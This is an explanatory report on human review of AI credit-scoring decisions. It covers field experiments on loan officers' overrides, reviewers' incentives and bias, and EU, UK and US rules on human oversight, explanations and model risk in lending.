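Reviewers did better in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu, an assistant professor at Arizona State University. The experiment varied whether loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu told ASU News that seeing the reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree, though they didn't disagree much more often. Overrides were most useful when the reasons seemed to contradict one another. Together, people and the algorithm made fewer false rejections without significantly more false approvals. Evaluators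 who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

At the invented lender, the file of a parent on leave might contain such a contradiction. If the model's reasons include both "no income" and "eight years with the same employer", an analyst has good reason to ask for a payslip.

Lu gave no figures in the interview, so the size of the improvement is unclear. To count false rejections, the researchers had to know or estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and the interview doesn't explain how they did this. If they estimated it, the finding about false rejections depends on how accurate the estimates were.

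These results seem to conflict with the FCA experiment, in which explanations made people worse at noticing flawed reasoning. Seeing the grades behind each recommendation also did not help participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* offers a possible reason for the difference. In its field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about applicants. Explanations may therefore help mainly when reviewers have enough other information to check them against.

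### Reviewers' incentives and workload

A reviewer who spots a mistake may still gain by leaving it alone. Suppose the invented lender pays an analyst 20 for each approval and takes back 60 for each default. On average, the analyst gains from approving anyone whose risk of default is below 20/60, or 33%. At that risk, the lender loses an average of 1,000 per loan. The deduction would have to be 120, six times the payment, to bring the analyst's break-even risk down to the lender's 16.7%. Even a deduction that large wouldn't influence an analyst who expects to leave before the loans mature.

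The Chinese lender encouraged its officers to compete on the number of loans they approved and displayed their progress on a large screen. Chen and colleagues compared how much the officers contributed to profit under different circumstances.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
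| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind the usual pace of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Employee who took the application works in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Approval falls just before or after a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
| Approval falls in the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.23 |

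Being behind the usual pace was associated with a loss more than three times as large as the officers' average contribution of 0.209 points. The company could probably have gained more by taking down the screen than by hiring better officers.

The figures for holidays and busy hours suggest that tired officers make worse decisions. The average officer approved about 790 loans in the year, each after a meeting, and also handled the applications that were refused. A lender that sends more cases to review without hiring more reviewers may therefore get less from each review.

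The researchers attribute the results for documents and other loans to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it performs better than people. Other explanations are possible. An officer who asks to see a business licence may be checking for the kind of wrong entry that case review is good at catching, and borrowers with several loans may be harder for people to judge.

On 1 July 2024, the company began to base officers' pay equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. After that, notes about family support and business prospects were linked to larger gains in profit. The losses linked to shared home provinces and remote areas were no longer significant, but those linked to falling behind colleagues, to borrowers with other loans and to fatigue grew. Officers who answer for defaults may rely more on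 their own judgement, even where the AI's is better. At about the same time, the company also separated the department that approves loans from the one that brings in applicants, so the new pay rule may not have caused all of these changes.

Reviewers can also be too cautious. Woo and colleagues suggest that LendingClub's staff may have raised interest rates partly to protect themselves.

Evidence from US car lending is less favourable to human judgement. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared automated with human underwriting in a randomised experiment, and automated underwriting did better. The experiment covered 2 million loan applications in 40 states, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the paper, human underwriters set prices too low in order to win business from rival lenders, and were worse at handling complex applications.

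This result is consistent with the small gain in China, because Jansen and colleagues compared people with a machine, whereas the Chinese officers started from the machine's recommendation. An officer who is worse than the model overall can still improve on its recommendations by changing only those where the officer has information the model lacks.

A lender can compare decision methods by randomly assigning similar applicants to each one and measuring the total profit per application, with every refusal counted as zero. A method that turns away many good customers will then earn less, even though the lender can't see how the refused applicants would have repaid.

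Reviewers may also become less attentive as models improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that better AI gives people less reason to pay attention, so a firm may get better results by pairing them with a weaker algorithm. If the invented lender's model makes a correctable mistake in one file in 50, an analyst who reads 20 files a day will see one only every two or three days, which makes it hard to stay alert.

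### Discrimination by reviewers

Banks often fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough thought. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants showed more algorithm aversion than automation bias, but the discriminatory model still affected whom they chose.

Without AI, the professionals as a whole favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men and chose fewer Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. The bankers who worked without AI showed no significant preference by gender or nationality, so the HR staff may account for much of the bias found without AI.

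People who follow advice only slightly more often than chance can still pass on its bias. The professionals with the generic AI made more than 5,700 choices in total, and a small, consistent influence adds up over that many decisions. A bank that measured only how often its staff agreed with the model would see them apparently making many independent judgements, and might conclude that review was protecting applicants.

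Before the experiment, 60% of participants said they preferred German applicants and 51% said they preferred men. Both Germans and Italians tended to favour their own nationality. These preferences influenced choices about equally whether participants worked with the fair model, the other model or no AI.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they saw their job as representing their employer, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even if these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Such a reviewer is unlikely to object to a company policy like Earnest's use of college default rates. The interviewees were volunteers and may have been more interested in fairness than most of their colleagues.

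To find bias in overrides, a lender has to compare them across many applicants, just as it does for a model. Suppose analysts approve 12% of the men and 7% of the women whom the model recommends rejecting. After finding this gap, the lender would still have to check whether the analysts had better evidence about the men, such as more complete documents.

### How often and when to override

The right number of overrides depends mainly on how often they are correct. Suppose the invented lender's model recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants. Of these, 100 have a true risk of 10% and would each earn the lender 400 on average. The other 900 have a true risk of 25% and would each lose it 500 on average. An analyst who approves half of the good applicants adds 20,000. If the analyst also wrongly approves 5% of the others, those 45 loans lose 22,500, so review leaves the lender 2,500 worse off. With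 these figures, review is profitable only if more than five in nine overrides are correct.

If the analyst wrongly approves only 2% of the 900, the lender loses 9,000 on them, leaving a gain of 11,000. At half an hour per file, reading all 1,000 takes 500 hours, so the gain is 22 per hour, which may not cover the analyst's pay. The lender might still want the review to help applicants who would otherwise be wrongly refused. But it would get more from the same hours by choosing files where the analyst is likely to learn something, such as those with contradictory reasons or an unusual source of income.

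The Chinese officers' 60.9% is the share of approved loans that the AI had recommended rejecting, not the share of the AI's rejections that officers reversed. It therefore may not be as high by this standard as it seems, or conflict with Lu's warning about excessive disagreement. In the sample, it amounts to about 11,300 loans. If the AI recommended 15,000 rejections in all, officers reversed 75% of them, and if it recommended 100,000, they reversed 11%. Calculating the actual rate would require data on the rejected applications.

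The evidence best supports overriding the model when an analyst has a specific fact that the model lacks, or when the model's reasons don't match the applicant's file. It gives little support to overrides based on a general feeling about an applicant. One of the Chinese officers told Chen and colleagues that more than a decade of experience made officers better judges than the AI, but officers did worst with borrowers who had loans elsewhere, a group where experience might be expected to help. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A lender could ask analysts to state the new fact and how they checked it, then compare repayment across the kinds of reason they give.

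Overrides that turn an approval into a rejection need more scrutiny, because the lender doesn't find out whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. A lender could require a second analyst to agree to these overrides, or grant a random sample of the loans anyway to see whether they are repaid.

To learn whether review helps overall, the lender could randomly send some applications to an analyst and let the model decide the rest. The number of applications needed in each group is roughly

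n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of profit per application and d is the difference that the lender wants to detect. With the 10,000 applicants used earlier to illustrate the parental-leave error, s is about 1,560. Detecting a gain of 50 per application would take about 15,300 applications in each group. The invented lender receives that many in about a year, and would need another 12 months for the last loans to mature.

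A lender that has to review every application could instead compare kinds of review, for example by showing explanations of the model's output to only half of its analysts.

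## What regulators require of human oversight in lending

EU and UK law gives many refused applicants the right to have a person review the decision, so a lender may have to offer this review even if its own tests show that it loses money. US federal law instead gives refused applicants the right to know why they were refused. Bank supervisors also examine how banks test their models.

Some of these requirements are laws, and a regulator or court can penalise a lender for breaking them. Others are guidance that describes what supervisors consider good practice. Banks tend to follow guidance too, because the same examiners will review them again.

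### A person who can change the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract, the applicant explicitly consents or a law authorises it. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

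In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the Schufa case (C-634/21) that a credit bureau's production of a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused an applicant who had a poor Schufa score. Schufa disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. Credit bureaus had argued that Article 22 didn't apply to them because they only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. Under that reading, applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bureau could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

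How strongly a lender draws on a score is a question of fact. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores almost every time. The score would clearly be decisive if the invented lender refused 98 of every 100 applicants with a low bureau score, but much less clearly so if it refused 60 and its analysts approved the other 40 after reading the applicants' documents. A lender can't know its legal position without counting how often its staff depart from the score.

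The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive largely avoids this problem. It has applied since 20 November 2026, mainly to consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages. Applicants can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. They can get an explanation, present their case and have the lender review the decision. The lender must tell refused applicants about this right.

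Suppose the invented lender's model puts an applicant at 18%, and an analyst looks at the case and refuses the loan. The lender could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a person made the decision. The applicant can still ask for a review under the directive, because the model's estimate was part of the assessment.

The EU AI Act classes most AI for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles concern oversight of the system as a whole, and neither requires a person to review every loan.

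Lenders don't have to meet these duties yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether ordinary retraining would count.

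The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lenders can generally make automated decisions without relying on contract, consent or a specific law. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Lenders must tell applicants about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a lender can't avoid these duties by having an employee confirm every refusal without reviewing it.

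The US has no general federal right to human review of a credit decision.

The EU and UK rights to human intervention help only applicants who use them. In the earlier example of an appeals process, nine in ten wrongly refused applicants never appealed. Telling people about their right should increase appeals, but they still won't know whether their refusal was a mistake. The most useful part of these rights may be the applicant's chance to give their own view. For example, a parent on leave can send in a payslip, which supplies the fact the model lacked.

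### Reasons for a refusal

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to explain refusals. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must give the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. These duties apply whatever kind of model the lender uses. A lender can't just attribute a refusal to its AI, the mortgage lawyer Peter Idziak told Sexton (2026) in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*.

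The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to name the factor that actually counted against an applicant, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But lenders don't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

This limits what a notice can reveal about a flawed feature. If the invented lender's model gives debt collections twice the proper weight, a notice that lists "debt collections" is still accurate, and the applicant cannot detect the error. The lender also doesn't have to state the income figure it used, so a parent on leave may never learn that the software recorded their income as zero.

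Applicants can check their credit reports more easily. If a lender relied on one, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau that supplied the report. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors. This helps when a report lists the same debt collection twice, but not with an error like Equifax's fixed date, which left the reports themselves correct.

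EU law requires more. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the case of a customer who was refused a phone contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. Counterfactual explanations like this showed some promise in Cau and Spano's experiment.

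People in the EU can also request a copy of the personal data a lender holds about them, which may be more useful for finding mistakes. In the FCA experiment, participants who saw only the data were better at spotting flawed reasoning than those who saw the algorithm's logic.

### Unequal effects under US law

An applicant can't tell from a list of reasons whether a feature affects one group more than another. US regulators used to address this through the doctrine of disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a neutral practice can be illegal discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the harm is unintended. The invented lender's treatment of parental-leave pay would be a good example if most of the affected parents were women.

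On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed this "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule's effective date was 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

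The OCC deleted disparate impact from its examiners' handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023), in July 2025, the same month that Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

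The CFPB's legal argument depends on ECOA's wording, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex without expressly mentioning effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued on 27 May, arguing in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent practice by Congress, regulators and courts. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the other plaintiffs are Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS and SolasAI sell fair-lending analysis, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

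The plaintiffs want the court to cancel the rule, but National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that they did not seek a preliminary injunction to block it in the meantime. Elena Babinecz, who used to manage the CFPB's rulemaking on ECOA, told the publication that the agency acknowledges in its own cost-benefit analysis that the rule will lead to more discrimination.

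Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over home loans. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has interpreted the Fair Housing Act to allow such claims. A feature that disproportionately excludes Black applicants could therefore expose a lender to a federal claim over its mortgages but, under the new rule, not over its car loans. States can also enforce their own laws.

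The change weakens one of lenders' main reasons to compare groups. Flawed features are usually accidents, so a regulator who looks only for intent will miss most of them. Lenders still have a financial reason to test. The invented lender, for example, loses 120,000 in expected profit by refusing 300 parents. But lenders will look for such a loss only if they suspect it, whereas the threat of a disparate-impact claim gave them a reason to test even when their loan records looked fine.

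### Oversight of the model

In April 2026, the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve replaced the main US guidance on testing models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes validation as checking a model's design and assumptions, comparing its output with real outcomes, and monitoring it as customers or markets change. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get the model changed.

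The guidance covers models such as boosted trees and logistic regressions. Simple if-then rules with no statistical theory behind them don't count as models, so the guidance probably wouldn't cover Earnest's automatic refusal of people without a green card. It is addressed to banks, and many fintech lenders aren't banks. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

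For models bought from vendors, the agencies recommend that banks learn how the model works and compare its results with outcomes, but acknowledge that vendors may withhold their code and data. Comparing results with outcomes would not have caught the fixed-date error at Equifax, because the company corrected it before any affected loan could be 90 days overdue.

The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance covers models in general and does not mention credit scoring or overrides. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on how banks use them.

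The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The old guidance, issued in 2011, carried more weight in practice. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule. The article supports removing a framework that didn't suit language models but criticises the agencies for not replacing it.

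By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in every routine bank examination, according to Sexton and Quartz (2026), both citing Reuters. Examiners asked how banks structured human review and whether they could shut a system down in an emergency. According to Quartz, the questions were mainly fact-finding, and the agencies had not required specific practices.

EU law is stricter for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires them to supplement statistical models with human judgement and oversight. Reviews must look for errors caused by the model's weaknesses, and reviewers must consider relevant information the model leaves out. This comes closer than the other rules to describing useful review because it specifies what the reviewer should contribute. However, it is meant to protect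 the bank from losses rather than applicants from wrongful refusal.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap on generative AI and agents when it announced, in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help examiners assess how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order published in October, and doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. The OCC (2026) disclosed that it had prepared the framework with AI's help and that a person had reviewed, edited and approved it.

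The framework mostly concerns generative AI and agents, because the April guidance still covers other models. If an agent at the invented lender read applicants' payslips and passed the income figures to a boosted-tree model, examiners would use the framework for the agent and the April guidance for the model. An error about parental-leave pay could begin with the agent and show up only in the model's predictions, so someone would have to check the two together.

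The OCC suggests judging an AI system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it to act, and how much human oversight it gets, with technical sophistication mattering less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This is sensible in general, but internal drafting can be risky in lending. If a language model leaves a severance payment out of its summary, the analyst may refuse the loan without knowing about the money.

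Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises how the OCC distinguishes two forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC suggests choosing between them partly by how reversible the decisions are and how many the system makes.

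Someone monitoring loan approvals, however, may see no reason to intervene until defaults appear. The OCC also suggests that, besides average performance, banks monitor rare events that could cause serious harm. This is good advice for lenders because the parental-leave error barely changes the averages.

The framework creates no legal requirements, and its advice is mostly about what banks "may" or "could" do. But banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

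### Better Markets' criticism

Better Markets, a US non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, argues that the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the OCC has not addressed the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and has left banks to work out how AI affects fair lending. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

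Regulation B already gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons, and the OCC's framework doesn't change banks' legal obligations. The demand for explanations would therefore add the most if it required lenders to disclose the values the model used. The case for audits is stronger, because an independent auditor could compare thousands of applications and find a feature like Earnest's college default rate, which no single applicant could detect. An audit of approved loans alone would still miss many wrong refusals.

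Better Markets also objects to how the OCC classifies AI. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it creates or changes risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risk. For example, a flawed scoring model can cause bad loans and illegal discrimination, and the people who manage those risks need to know about it. A separate AI department might count the bank's models without understanding how a wrong income figure affects an applicant.

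Phillip Basil of Better Markets replies that the framework is inconsistent on this point, and that the classification affects which limits and controls banks build. His criticism has some merit. The OCC doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning the amount of AI risk they are willing to accept, but Morrison Foerster's summary lists setting one among the things boards and senior managers may do. These statements are compatible, since a suggested step can still be optional, but they give a bank little idea of what examiners would prefer.

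A separate category would help most with faults that several departments share. If the same misread payslips feed the invented lender's credit model, its fraud checks and its marketing, each department may see only a minor problem. For this reason, the April guidance recommends assessing models together as well as individually, but it doesn't cover agents. The OCC says its framework may help banks trace AI risks across departments, but it doesn't require them to add those risks up.

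Basil also complains that the OCC omitted a basic principle of bank supervision, that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. The framework does suggest that they identify accountable executives, but that is weaker than saying the board itself is responsible.

### Reviewing cases or answering for the whole system

Regulators elsewhere also disagree about how much a human in the loop achieves. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. In its existing guidance on model risk, the Bank already asks banks that use their own models for capital calculations to make a named senior manager responsible for managing that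 risk.

The invented lender's figures partly support this view. The lender receives about 30,000 applications a year and refuses 13% of them, or 3,900. At half an hour each, checking every refusal would take 1,950 hours, slightly more than one full-time analyst works in a year. The analyst would see applications from about 900 parents on leave each year and could correct their income figures one at a time, whereas a manager responsible for the whole system could have the software fixed once.

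But the manager first has to learn about the error. It doesn't show up in the lender's default records, because the parents never get loans and the model's predictions for everyone else are accurate. The analyst could find it within days by comparing payslips with the recorded incomes. With Equifax's fixed date, however, reading files would have revealed almost nothing, and someone had to compare scores across the whole system.

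Accountability also doesn't guarantee good decisions. A manager who answers only for losses has an incentive to be too cautious, just like an analyst who answers only for defaults. Accountability would protect applicants only if the manager also answered for wrong refusals, which requires an estimate of how many there are.

One justification for case review doesn't depend on profit or accuracy. Applicants may reasonably want a person to hear their explanation before refusing a loan that affects where they can live. A senior manager who answers to the regulator for the average quality of 30,000 decisions can't provide that hearing. Regulators could therefore keep a right to individual review while relying mainly on other methods to find faults in the model.

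### Which rules require evidence from outcomes

Most of the rules require lenders to take certain steps, such as giving reasons for their decisions, but not to show that those decisions turned out well. The table compares these requirements.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence about approved loans | Evidence about refused applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU capital rules | Binding on banks that use their own models for capital | Compare predicted and actual default rates, and analyse overrides | None |
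| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | Monitor the system's performance throughout its life | Use data that suit the people the system will assess |
| GDPR Article 22 and Consumer Credit Directive | Binding | None | Review of single cases on request |
| US Regulation B | Binding | None | Keep applications, usually for 25 months |
| US model guidance of April 2026 | Guidance | Compare the model's output with outcomes | None specified |

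The EU's capital rules have the strictest requirements for tracking delayed outcomes. Banks must regularly compare predicted with actual default rates for each risk grade and explain any unexpected gap. Article 172 also requires them to record when staff override a rating and who made the override, and to analyse how the affected loans perform, including by employee.

This rule tests human judgement more directly than most rules do, but the results will often be inconclusive. If an employee makes two overrides a week, it would take about a year and ten months to show that loans with a predicted default rate of 10% actually default at 20%, including 12 months for the last loans to mature. The analysis also covers only loans the bank made, so it cannot show whether an employee turns good applicants away.

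Capital rules may encourage caution in lending. Banks must add a margin to their risk estimates to allow for error, which makes sense when they are deciding how much capital to hold. If a bank used the same inflated estimates to decide on loans, it would turn down some applicants who deserved credit.

The April US guidance also relies heavily on comparing predictions with outcomes, and lets the method vary with the available data. A bank could follow it carefully while testing predictions only on approved loans. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which could include profit lost by wrongly refusing loans, but they don't ask banks to estimate that lost profit.

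The AI Act comes closest to addressing missing outcomes. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. A credit model assesses everyone who applies, so data on approved borrowers alone seem inadequate. The capital rules, by contrast, require data that represent a bank's actual borrowers. The Act doesn't specify how a lender should represent people whose repayment nobody observed. Reject inference might satisfy a regulator, although several common methods did no better than ignoring rejected applicants in Kozodoi and colleagues' tests.

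Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased output affects the data it later learns from. A lender creates such a loop when it retrains a model only on loans that the model approved. But the article covers only systems that continue to learn after deployment, and none of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops let a credit model do that. A bank that retrains its model once a year and releases a new version can create the same loop but arguably falls outside the article.

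Regulation B requires lenders to keep applications for 25 months, which preserves the records they need for rescoring after they find a fault. But a lender with a 24-month performance window would have only about a month between getting the full results and being allowed to delete applications from the same period. Such a lender should keep them longer if privacy law permits.

No rule in the table requires a lender to approve some refused applicants at random, which is the most direct way to measure wrong refusals. The Consumer Credit Directive may even limit this practice in the EU, because it allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. The invented lender would normally refuse an applicant with a 20% risk of default, but that applicant might well qualify under the directive, while an applicant with a 60% risk almost certainly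 would not. EU lenders could therefore probably test for errors just above their cutoff, but they would need other evidence about people whose risk the model greatly overstates.
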